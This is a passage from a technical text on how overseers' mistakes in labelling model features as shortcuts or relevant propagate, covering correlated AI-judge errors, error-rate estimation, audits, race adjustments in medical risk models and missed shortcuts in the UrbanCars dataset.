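Now suppose all the labels are correct, but an overseer misjudged one of ten features. The error rate is again 10%, but this mistake affects how the model treats all 10,000 examples, and it would affect all 100,000 in the larger dataset. Collecting more examples does not reduce its effect, because the overseer's judgment is an instruction about how to use the examples.

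Errors don't average out across features either, because there are so few features. If an overseer has an independent 90% chance of being right about each of ten features, the chance of getting all ten right is only 35%. A mistake about a minor feature may hardly matter, but a mistake about the main relevant feature could ruin the model.

Larger projects have the same difficulty within each category. Crowd workers judged 5,000 ImageNet features, but only five per category. Random errors in masks are closer to ordinary label noise. If overseers draw a separate mask for each picture, the many correct masks can outweigh the occasional wrong one. But a misunderstanding about what to mask would affect every picture.

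Errors in verdicts also tend to depend on the content. If a clinical sign is unfamiliar, most overseers may distrust it for the same reason. Angluin and Laird give an example of how such errors can mislead a learner even when most labels are right. The data contain two kinds of item, both truly positive. The first kind makes up 10% of the data and is mislabeled 60% of the time, while the second makes up the other 90% and is mislabeled 48% of the time. The right rule, which calls both kinds positive, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that calls only the first kind negative disagrees with 47.2%, so it fits the labels better, and more data of the same sort will make a learner more likely to choose it.

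### Repeating the judgment

The simplest check is to ask several overseers about each feature without letting them see one another's answers. If five overseers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 94% of the time.

A shared misconception limits how accurate a majority vote can be. Suppose all five overseers are wrong together about one feature in ten, and on the rest they err independently and are each right 89% of the time. Each overseer is still 80% reliable, but the majority is now right only 89% of the time. Adding more overseers with the same misconception cannot raise that above 90%.

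*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured shared errors among AI judges, language models that decide which of two answers is better. If r is the average correlation between the judges' errors, then n judges provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. For ten judges with r = 0.206, that is about 3.5. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise the figure above 1/r, or about 4.9. The formula describes how precisely the judges' average error rate can be estimated, not how accurate a majority vote will be.

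More accurate judges were not more independent. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on one set of 400 pairs of answers, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Diversity helped more than accuracy by this measure. Six frontier models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open models raised the figure to 3.8. Judging answers is a different task from judging features, so these numbers may not apply to feature labels. Still, they are a reason not to treat a panel of leading models as several independent overseers.

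Repeated checks can even do harm if someone treats them as independent. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) models reviewers who pass or fail an existing label and may share a lasting bias. It proves that if the reviewers' bias towards a wrong label is stronger than their ability to spot errors, a calculation that assumes independence gives that label an ever higher probability of being right as checks accumulate.

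Accounting for the bias prevents this false certainty, but it may not reveal whether the label is correct. At one strength of bias, a wrong label that the bias favours passes exactly as often as a correct label with no bias. At that strength, if the label starts with a 70% chance of being correct and the bias has a 30% chance of being present, confidence in the label settles at 84%, however many reviews follow.

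A different kind of evidence can break the tie. In Yang and colleagues' model, a fresh label helps on average, unless the bias distorts the label and the reviews in the same proportion. This suggests asking a new overseer to judge the feature from scratch and changing what that person sees, for instance by adding images that exaggerate the feature to the usual heatmap.

### Estimating each overseer's error rates

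When overseers judge the same features, their disagreements can show who is more reliable even if nobody knows the right answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) developed the standard method, originally for errors in patient records.

The method generally needs three overseers. Two overseers who each answer "shortcut" or "relevant" can produce four combinations of answers, but only three of the frequencies are independent because all four add up to 100%. There are five unknowns: the share of features that are shortcuts, and two error rates for each overseer. With three overseers, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* makes the same argument for three observers and gives an example in which three radiologists independently evaluated the same patients.

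In a simplified version of the inference, the overseers err independently, and each is equally likely to err in either direction. Two overseers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are p and q, then 2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

Suppose overseers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of features, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If p is overseer 1's accuracy, then (2p − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2p − 1 = 0.8 and p = 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for overseer 2 and 70% for overseer 3. Taking the negative square roots would give 10%, 20% and 30%, which fit the votes equally well, so the method works only if we also assume that overseers are usually right.

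The full method estimates two error rates for each overseer, one for missing shortcuts and one for forbidding relevant features, because an overseer may often make the first mistake but rarely the second. It starts from a rough guess at these rates and alternates between two steps. The first step uses the current rates to calculate the probability that each feature is a shortcut. For example, if half of all features are shortcuts and the three overseers have error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in both directions, overseer 1 might call a feature a shortcut while the other two call it relevant. The probability of these answers is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 if the feature is a shortcut and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 if it is relevant. The feature therefore has a 0.054 / 0.110, or 49%, chance of being a shortcut, even though two of the three overseers called it relevant. The second step recalculates the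 error rates, counting this feature as 49% of a shortcut and 51% of a relevant feature. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing much.

Unequal error rates make some verdicts much more informative than others. If an overseer catches 60% of shortcuts and wrongly forbids only 2% of relevant features, a verdict of "shortcut" multiplies the odds that the feature is a shortcut by 0.60 / 0.02 = 30. A verdict of "relevant" multiplies those odds by 0.40 / 0.98, or about 0.4, which is weaker evidence that the feature is relevant. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives the general formula.

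All of this depends on the overseers making independent errors. Suppose that overseer 1 is right 90% of the time. Overseers 2 and 3 learned from the same misleading guide, so they always give the same answer and are right 70% of the time. Overseer 1 agrees with each of them on 66% of features, and they agree with each other on 100%. The calculation above then gives an accuracy of 66% for overseer 1 and 100% for the other two, because it counts their shared errors as correct, and the best overseer appears to be the worst.

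Even with correct error rates for each annotator, a calculation can badly misjudge which label is right if it ignores how the annotators' votes depend on one another. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct an example with three annotators, two of whom usually agree with each other and differ from the third. For one set of votes in which those two disagree, a calculation that assumes independence gives one label a probability of 96.8%, while the true probability, accounting for dependence, is 3.8%.

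Statistical models can allow for such dependence if there is enough data. With six AI judges, Balasubramanian and colleagues' best model was 90% accurate at deciding whether a passage answered a question, compared with 82% for a weighted majority vote that assumed independence. For spotting toxic comments, the figures were 79% and 72%. But these statistical models learned from 2,500 and 3,000 items, far more than the number of features overseers usually judge for one model. Analyzing votes alone also cannot reveal a misconception that every overseer shares.

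*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out that Dawid and Skene's model doesn't account for some items being harder than others. The GLAD model does, but it assumes that annotators are equally likely to err in either direction. This is a drawback for feature verdicts because wrongly forbidding a feature and missing a shortcut can do very different amounts of harm.

Guo, Yi and Wang (2024), in *Learning from Noisy Labels via Conditional Distributionally Robust Optimization*, allow for errors in the estimated probabilities themselves. Their method trains for the worst case among all probabilities within a chosen distance of the estimate, and assigns labels only where it has high confidence. By the same logic, overseers should leave a feature with a 49% chance of being a shortcut unlabeled until there is better evidence. However, the method protects only against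 errors within the chosen distance, and a widespread misconception could cause a larger error.

### Planted features

Organisers can test overseers, rather than rely on votes alone, by including features whose status is already known, such as the grey square in the digit images, and counting how often overseers judge them correctly. These features should include both shortcuts and relevant features, because an overseer who forbids everything would catch every shortcut. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples for a similar purpose, since calculating how much errors overlap requires knowing which answers are wrong.

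Planting a modest number of features gives only a rough estimate of an overseer's reliability. If an overseer catches 18 of 20 planted shortcuts, the observed rate is 90%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%.

Weaker overseers can still be useful, because their verdicts provide evidence once their error rates are known. Even an overseer who is usually wrong is informative, since the organiser can reverse their verdicts. For AI judges, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that when trusted labels are limited, using them to calibrate the whole panel was usually better than using them to select the most accurate judges.

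The main weakness of this approach is that planted features may be easier to judge than real ones. A grey square in the corner of a picture is clearly unrelated to the digit shown, but experts disagree about whether the skin around a lesion is informative. An overseer could judge planted features almost perfectly and real ones much less accurately.

Alavi had a related problem when testing whether a model reacted to edits of an image. The test compared the reaction with the model's response to harmless edits, but some images were so extreme that any large edit changed the model's output. The harmless edits therefore had to be the same kind as the tested edit, such as swapping one background for another of the same type. Planted features should likewise resemble the real ones in type and prominence. This is hardest for subtle features, because organisers, too, are often unsure whether the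 model may use them.

### Auditing a random sample

In an audit, someone draws a random sample of the real verdicts, checks each one by a better method and counts the errors. If a sample of n verdicts contains no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is the value u for which (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05. For 50 verdicts, u is 5.8%. The Clopper-Pearson bound extends this to samples with errors, and Alavi uses it to audit automated edits.

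| Verdicts audited | Errors found | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 50 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 50 | 2 | 12.1% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

It is best to audit "shortcut" and "relevant" verdicts separately. The ImageNet workers marked about one feature in eight as a shortcut, so a random sample of 50 verdicts would contain only about six shortcut verdicts. Even if all six were right, the error rate among shortcut verdicts could be as high as 39%. Alavi also audits each type of edit separately. Separate audits give a slightly looser bound for each type, because the bounds must share the overall risk of a false assurance.

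The bound is reliable only if the auditor's answers are correct, which Alavi's guarantee assumes. If the auditor learned from the same textbook as the overseers, finding no errors in the sample shows only that they agree. Better answers require outside information, such as another hospital's data or an experiment on the feature. The sample also has to be random and exclude cases that helped to produce the verdicts. If the auditor reuses those cases or picks verdicts that look doubtful, the formula doesn't apply to the verdicts outside the sample.

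An average error rate can help a developer decide how much weight to give the corrections in training, but a low average doesn't guarantee that the most important verdict is right. If a model has only ten features, it makes more sense to audit all ten, starting with those that affect its predictions most.

None of these procedures finds a shortcut that nobody thought to judge. Repeated judgments, estimated error rates and audits all start from a list of features, so they would have missed the dark corners in the skin-lesion photographs. Alavi's guarantee also doesn't cover shortcuts that none of the edits change. Planting features can help slightly if organisers don't tell overseers about some of them and count how many the overseers report. But a good score would show only that overseers notice shortcuts like the planted ones.

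## What happens when a relevant feature is forbidden

If an overseer wrongly forbids a relevant feature and no check catches the mistake, the model loses the information in that feature. Retraining also shifts weight onto the remaining features that correlate with the forbidden one, and those correlations may not hold once people use the model.

### A model with two features

Suppose a model must predict y = x₁ + 0.5x₂, so both features are relevant. Each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation in the training data is 0.6. A linear model trained on both features recovers the weights 1 and 0.5 and predicts y perfectly.

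An overseer now forbids x₁, and a developer retrains the model on x₂ alone. The weight that minimises squared error is the covariance of y and x₂ divided by the variance of x₂. The variance is 1, and the covariance is 1 × 0.6 (through x₁) + 0.5 × 1 (from x₂ itself) = 1.1. So the weight on x₂ rises from 0.5 to 1.1, and the extra 0.6 stands in for x₁. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

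The new model's error is y − 1.1x₂, which equals x₁ − 0.6x₂. The average squared error is 1 + 0.6² − 2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. When the model is used, the two features may have a different correlation, r′. The weight stays at 1.1, so the average squared error becomes 1 + 0.6² − 2 × 0.6 × r′, or 1.36 − 1.2r′.

| Correlation in use | Error of the retrained model (weight 1.1) | Error if x₂ had kept its weight of 0.5 | Error of always predicting the average |
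|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (as in training) | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.85 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.55 |
| 0 | 1.36 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| −0.6 | 2.08 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The original model would make no error in any row. In the last two rows, the retrained model does worse than a model that ignores its input. The prohibition has turned x₂ into a partial shortcut, because 0.5 of its weight is reliable and the other 0.6 depends on a correlation that may change.

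More generally, let y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ have unit variance and a correlation of r in training and r′ in use. If an overseer forbids x₁ and the model is retrained, the weight on x₂ becomes b₂ + b₁r, and the average squared error in use is b₁²(1 + r² − 2rr′). If the correlation stays the same, this is b₁²(1 − r²). Keeping the old weight on x₂ would give an error of b₁², so for positive r, retraining helps only if r′ is more than r/2. Collecting more training data doesn't reduce any of these errors.

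The model also loses more accuracy for some people than for others. Someone with x₂ = 2 and x₁ = 1.2 has exactly the x₁ that the correlation suggests, and the retrained model correctly predicts 2.2. For someone with x₂ = 0 and x₁ = 2, it predicts 0 when the true value is 2.

### Removing a real shortcut can also cost accuracy

A correction can reduce accuracy even when the overseer was right. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) studied a case that should favour removal. The relevant features fully determine the answer, and the shortcut is a combination of those features, so it adds no information. But the model is overparameterised, meaning it has more features than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared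 weights.

In their simplest example, y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the shortcut is s = z₁ + αz₂ for a fixed number α. The one training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Without the shortcut, the smallest weights that fit are 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂, and their squares sum to 4. With the shortcut, the model can fit the example with weights of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, and their squares sum to 2.

Since s contains αz₂, the second model has an effective weight of α on z₂, even though z₂ never varied in training. The true weight is 2. If α is between 0 and 4, it is closer to 2 than 0 is, so removing the shortcut increases the error. If α is negative or above 4, removing the shortcut reduces the error.

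Removing a shortcut can hurt one group and help another. Suppose the target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, the shortcut is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and the model has a single training example in which only z₁ is non-zero. The effective weights on z₁, z₂ and z₃ are 2, 2 and −2 with the shortcut, and 2, 0 and 0 without it. Since the true weights are all 2, removing the shortcut hurts people who differ mainly in z₂ and helps those who differ mainly in z₃.

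In general, removing the shortcut changes a group's squared error by 2wC − w²B. Here w is the model's weight on the shortcut, B is the shortcut's variance within the group along directions that the training data do not cover, and C is its covariance with the target within the group along those same directions. Khani and Liang prove that the correlation between shortcut and label is generally not enough to tell whether removal will help, even in a dataset where the two are independent.

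They then trained small neural networks to tell whether celebrities in CelebA photographs were wearing lipstick. The shortcut was a label for whether the person wore earrings. The networks had only 1,000 labelled examples, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the earrings label | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
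| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Average accuracy fell by 1 point, while worst-group accuracy rose by almost 26. An overseer who cared about the worst group would count this as a success, but accuracy for people wearing both lipstick and earrings fell by 11 points.

The second experiment used Wikipedia comments that raters had labelled as toxic or not. Khani and Liang replaced 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", with a single placeholder. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. For comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless comments but fell by 40 points on toxic ones.

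Some of that loss may come from forbidding a relevant feature. Khani and Liang found that some comments are toxic when they refer to one group but not when they refer to another, so a model needs the identity term to classify them. They also found biased labels, such as a toxic rating for "username is gay". An identity term can therefore be relevant in one comment and a shortcut in another, so a single rule that allows or forbids it in every comment will be wrong for some of them.

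Removing one shortcut can also make a model depend more on others. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour, the gap between the lipstick model's ordinary accuracy and its accuracy with the least favourable earrings label grew slightly, from 15.4 to 16.8 points.

Losses of this kind shrink with more data, unlike those in the two-feature example. Khani and Liang saw this when they placed pairs of handwritten digits side by side and used the right-hand digit as a shortcut to the left-hand one. The gap between the models with and without the shortcut narrowed as they used more labelled examples. A loss that persists as the training set grows is therefore more worrying.

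### Relevant features that annotators leave unedited

A correction can suppress a relevant feature even if nobody has called it a shortcut. This can happen when annotators make the smallest edit to a text that changes its correct label. The edit is meant to teach the model that the features they changed are relevant and the others are not.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The second says that the two children are eating something, which follows from the first. An annotator then changes "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence, so that it contradicts the first.

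The word "two" appears in both versions, once with each label, so it doesn't help predict the label in this pair. But changing "two" to "three" would also have produced a contradiction. If annotators keep editing verbs and leaving numbers unchanged, a model may learn to neglect numbers.

Joshi and He use a toy model to show how training can lose relevant features. The label is +1 or −1, and each feature equals the label times a fixed strength, plus random noise. To flip an example's label, an annotator shifts the edited features to values typical of the opposite label. If annotators edit every relevant feature, the shortcuts become unrelated to the label, and training gives them no weight. If annotators edit only some relevant features, the unedited ones also become unrelated to the label, and their weight drops to zero too.

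Partial editing can be worse than none. Suppose that the relevant features and the shortcuts have equally strong signals, each with squared strengths that sum to 1, and that the noise has a variance of 1. Let a be the edited features' share of the relevant signal. Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference from the predictions of a model that uses every relevant feature and no shortcuts, on data where the shortcuts are random. Under these assumptions, ordinary training has an error of 1/6, or about 0.17, and training with partial edits has an error of (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)). If annotators edit a quarter of the signal, that is 0.30. Partial edits do better than ordinary training only if they cover more than half of it. (Joshi and He put the threshold at about 77%, but their stated assumptions imply half.)

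In their main experiment, they sorted annotators' edits by type and trained a language model, RoBERTa, on 700 original examples and 700 versions with a single type of edit. They trained a comparison model on 1,400 unedited examples. The table gives the models' accuracy on examples with six types of edits.

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase changes | Number words | Negation | Deletions |
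|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase changes | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on other insertions by about 4 points but lowered it on negation by 14. Training on phrase changes did less damage, probably because that type is broad enough to include many of the other types. Each figure is an average of five runs, and some results varied by as much as 5 points between runs, so the smaller differences mean little.

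This method can make a model neglect unedited features, but it doesn't always. The results were more mixed on a set of yes/no questions, where only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edited. Adding negation edits lowered accuracy on word swaps from 65.8% to 63.2%, but adding word swaps improved accuracy on all four other types tested.

Joshi and He found that including more types of edit raised accuracy on a different collection of sentence pairs, with the number of examples fixed at 1,400. Increasing the number of edits helped less, and beyond about 2,000 examples the unedited data gave better results on that collection. The edits also strengthened an existing shortcut, the link between negation words and contradictions. On test examples where that link was misleading, accuracy was 49.6% after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on unedited data.

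### Race in medical risk models

In medicine, race is the most contested feature. Many tools that estimate a patient's risk have used it, and doctors and statisticians disagree about whether they should.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) argues that these adjustments should be reconsidered, because race is not a reliable proxy for genetic difference and developers often include it without knowing why it predicts the outcome. The American Heart Association's score for patients in hospital with heart failure adds three points for anyone who is not Black, and the association gives no reason for this. Black patients therefore appear to be at lower risk of dying, which could direct care away from them.

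Developers also have to choose among correlates, and their choices can look arbitrary. One calculator that estimated the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean gave lower estimates to African American and Hispanic women. The study behind it found that marital status and insurance type also predicted success, but the calculator left those out. A low estimate may discourage doctors from offering a vaginal birth to these women, who already have caesareans at higher rates than white women. Vyas and colleagues, discussing a similar adjustment for kidney function, conclude that as long as the cause of a racial difference is uncertain, medicine should favour practices that may reduce inequities over those that may worsen them.

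This argument concerns both relevance and harm. If a correlation with race comes from past treatment or living conditions, it may not hold in another hospital or decade. Even if it predicts accurately, it may be a bad basis for deciding who gets care, as asthma was in the pneumonia records.

The kidney adjustment is the strongest example. Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. According to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*, two standard equations raised the estimate for Black patients by 21.2% and 15.9%. Both equations were derived from large US cohorts, and the value of the adjustment in other countries was unclear. One justification was that Black people have more muscle on average, but later analyses cast doubt on this. A higher estimate makes the kidneys look healthier and can delay referral for a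 transplant.

In 2020, two US kidney organisations set up a task force to reconsider the adjustment. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* describes how the task force compared the alternatives on six criteria, including accuracy against measured kidney function and consequences for care. The task force recommended an equation that researchers had refitted without race, and US transplant centres had to adopt it in July 2022.

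Centres also had to give waiting time back to Black patients whom the old equation had delayed. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) followed 274 potentially eligible patients at a Chicago centre. Of these, 109 regained an average of 2.7 years, and 27 of them had received a kidney by July 2024. Another 104 regained no time because the centre could not find qualifying laboratory results. The regained time was a large practical benefit, but it doesn't measure whether the new equation is more accurate.

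The evidence on kidney equations is mixed. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, cite studies in which leaving out race made equations underestimate kidney function to different degrees in Black and white patients. They also tested removing race themselves, in a model that predicted whether colorectal cancer would return within three years, using records of 4,230 patients who had surgery for it in Southern California.

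The two versions of the model ranked patients equally well overall, with an AUC of 0.75. But the version without race was poorly calibrated for Black patients. It tended to overestimate risk for those at low risk and underestimate it for those at high risk. The calibration slope, which should be 1, was 1.51 without race and 1.09 with it.

The next table shows what happens if doctors follow up closely on every patient with a predicted risk of at least 5%. A missed recurrence is a patient below 5% whose cancer returned, and a false alarm is a patient at 5% or higher whose cancer did not return.

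| Patients | Missed recurrences, without race | Missed recurrences, with race | False alarms, without race | False alarms, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

At this threshold, the evidence is mixed on whether including race made the model fairer, though Khor and colleagues conclude that it did by several measures. Including race reduced missed recurrences in every minority group but widened the gap in false alarms from 5.6 to 17.8 points. A measure that combines the two kinds of error was slightly better without race for both Black and white patients. Many of the estimates are also imprecise. For example, the 95% interval for missed recurrences among Black patients without race in the model runs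 from 2.1% to 15.5%.

A larger study, *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model performance* (Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found clearer harm. It used data on 931,186 women to test the effect of removing race from a model that helps women decide how often to have mammograms. Overall AUC fell only from 0.682 to 0.677. But among Black women who developed advanced cancer while having annual mammograms, the share the model placed at intermediate or high risk fell from 75.3% to 47.5%. Among Asian women, that share rose from 6.1% to 16.7%.

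Including race also has a downside. With race, the model placed 58.5% of all Black women at intermediate or high risk, compared with 24.1% without it. Most of those women would never develop advanced cancer, and more screening brings false positives and unnecessary biopsies. Without race, the model predicted only 61% as many advanced cancers as occurred among annually screened Black women. With race, the predicted and actual totals matched in every group, but this is largely automatic, because a regression with a term for each group reproduces the group totals in the data used to fit it.

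### Race as a guide to unreliable data

A feature can be relevant because it shows how reliable another feature is. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied family history of colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history (5.9% against 8.4%), although slightly more of them developed the disease. They were also more likely to say they did not know their family history.

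Reporting a family history multiplied the odds of developing colorectal cancer within ten years by 1.74 among white participants and by 0.98 among Black participants, so the answer barely helped predict Black participants' risk. This is probably because many Black participants with affected relatives did not know about their family history, which makes "no known family history" less reassuring.

A model that cannot use race has to give the same answer the same weight for everyone. Zink and colleagues' race-blind model multiplied the odds by 1.26 for any participant with a family history. A version that let the effect vary by race multiplied them by 1.80 for white participants and 1.02 for Black participants. The race-blind model also underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants.

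The adjustment hardly changed how well the model ranked people. AUC rose from 0.606 to 0.613 overall and from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants. It had a larger effect on who would be flagged. Black participants made up 69.1% of the sample, 66.1% of the riskier half under the race-blind model, and 74.4% of the riskier half under the adjusted model.

An overseer who asked only whether race causes colorectal cancer would miss this use of the variable. But the finding doesn't justify race adjustments in general. Zink and colleagues warn that an adjustment can perpetuate disparities if the outcome it predicts is biased, for instance because one group's illnesses often go undiagnosed. They checked several alternative explanations and found that unequal reporting remained important, though other factors may contribute. Better records of family history would weaken the case for using race,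 because they would correct the errors directly.

Researchers can sometimes replace race in a model with other variables that capture what it stands for. Khor and colleagues mention clinical models in which researchers did this without making predictions less accurate for any group. Such a replacement meets the main objection of Vyas and colleagues and keeps the information that race provided. If no suitable variables exist, forbidding race requires a judgment about which errors are worse.

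### Rebuilding a forbidden feature from proxies

Removing a feature from the input doesn't guarantee that a model stops using it. The retrained two-feature model in effect estimates x₁ as 0.6x₂. If the remaining features predicted a forbidden one perfectly, a flexible model with enough data could make the same predictions as before. It would then lose no accuracy if the overseer had forbidden the feature by mistake, but a correct prohibition would also have no effect.

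*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton et al., 2017) examines a related case, in which models can use a protected attribute such as gender during training but not when making decisions. The training aims to give both groups favourable decisions equally often. If the other features reveal the attribute, a sufficiently flexible model can reconstruct it and treat the groups differently anyway. In a synthetic example, a classifier used hair length as a stand-in for gender. This favours long-haired men and disadvantages short-haired women, because the classifier acts on hair length rather than gender itself.

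Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found the same tendency in real image networks. They trained networks to recognise attributes such as smiling in CelebA photographs, with a penalty for giving positive answers for one group more often than for another. They tested how accurately a simple classifier could recover the group from each network's last layer. In 71 of 72 combinations of task and protected attribute, this accuracy tended to rise with the strength of the penalty. In one case, it rose by more than 8 percentage points and reached 98%.

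Both studies trained models to equalise outcomes between groups, which rewards a model for identifying the groups. Deleting a feature adds no such reward, so these results don't show that deletion alone makes a model more likely to infer the missing feature. They do show that an overseer can't confirm a correction just by checking that the forbidden feature is missing from the input.

### Signs of a wrongly forbidden feature

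Removing a relevant feature should lower accuracy even on data where no known shortcut misleads the model. If the data resemble the training set, this drop is only weak evidence that the feature was mislabeled. A drop on new data from the place where people will use the model is stronger evidence, because removing a shortcut should usually improve accuracy there or make little difference, as long as the training set was large enough.

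Rebalancing the old data is not a good substitute. If each of the four lipstick-and-earrings groups counted equally, removing the earrings label would raise average accuracy from 73.3% to 77.6%. But weighting the groups equally makes any feature uninformative about the label, so the same calculation could favour removing a relevant one.

Weight should also move to the forbidden feature's correlates, as when x₂'s weight rose from 0.5 to 1.1. In a linear model, a developer can compare the weights before and after the correction. In a neural network, they can change one feature at a time and see how much more the output responds than it did before the correction. The developer can use the shift to identify the correlations that now matter most and check whether they will hold in use. Removing a shortcut can also cause a shift, so a shift doesn't prove that the overseer was wrong.

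The losses should be largest in the groups for whom the feature carried the most information, and an average can hide them almost completely. The breast cancer model's overall AUC fell by 0.005, but the model missed many more of the advanced cancers in Black women. A reward model, which scores another model's answers, might do worst on questions that need long answers if an overseer forbade it to consider length. Finding such losses requires knowing who or what belongs to each group, so a hospital that removes race from a risk model may still need to record it to see whom the removal has harmed.

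## What happens when a real shortcut is missed

A shortcut that no overseer has marked stays in the model, and correcting a different shortcut can make the unmarked one more harmful. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* using UrbanCars, a dataset they built from composite images with a car in the centre, a background, and a second object on the right. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. The background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the second object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) are both shortcuts.

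In training, each shortcut matches the type of car in 95% of images, independently of the other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of images, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%, which is only about 20 of the 8,000 training images.

Li and colleagues tested four methods that use shortcut labels, mostly to reweight or resample the training images. In some runs they labeled only one shortcut, as if an overseer had noticed the background but not the object, or the reverse. The table shows accuracy on test images where one or both shortcuts are misleading, calculated from the accuracy drops they report.

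| Shortcut labelled | Method | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Background | Group DRO | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Background | DI | 96.9% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
| Background | SUBG | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Background | DFR | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| Object | Group DRO | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
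| Object | DI | 58.1% | 97.0% | 58.4% |
| Object | SUBG | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Object | DFR | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% |

In all eight corrected models, accuracy fell on images where only the missed shortcut was misleading and rose where both shortcuts were. SUBG with labels for the object had the worst trade-off. It gained about 2 points where both shortcuts were misleading and lost 49 where only the background was, although the training data cont 19 times as many images of the latter kind. Worst-group accuracy alone would show a small improvement, so Li and colleagues measure each kind of image separately. With labels for both shortcuts, DI scored between 86.8% and 89.4% whether the background, the object or both were misleading, but its accuracy on images like the training set was 89.0%, compared with 97.6% for ordinary training.

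Automatic methods can miss shortcuts in the same way. EIIL's results, for example, depend on which shortcut its first, biased model has learned. After one pass through the UrbanCars training data, an ordinary network's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were 71% to 72%. When guided by a one-pass model, EIIL reduced the accuracy drop for misleading backgrounds to 4.2 points, but the drop for misleading objects was 24.7 points. With a two-pass model, the drop was 21.5 points for backgrounds and 6.8 for objects.

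The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues altered the texture of ImageNet images during training to make a network less reliant on texture. Adding a watermark to pictures of cartons then raised accuracy on them by 36 points, compared with 30 without the altered textures. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images of cartons, so the difference is three pictures. Across all 1,000 categories, the accuracy lost to watermarks rose only from 25.4 to 25.9 points.

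Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, warn that removing one shortcut may increase a model's reliance on a stronger one. In their tests on part of ImageNet, backgrounds misled networks more than watermarks did, and networks trained with both shortcuts performed in between. This is only indirect evidence, because they compared networks trained with different shortcuts instead of correcting one shortcut in a single model.

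### Why a correct correction can hurt

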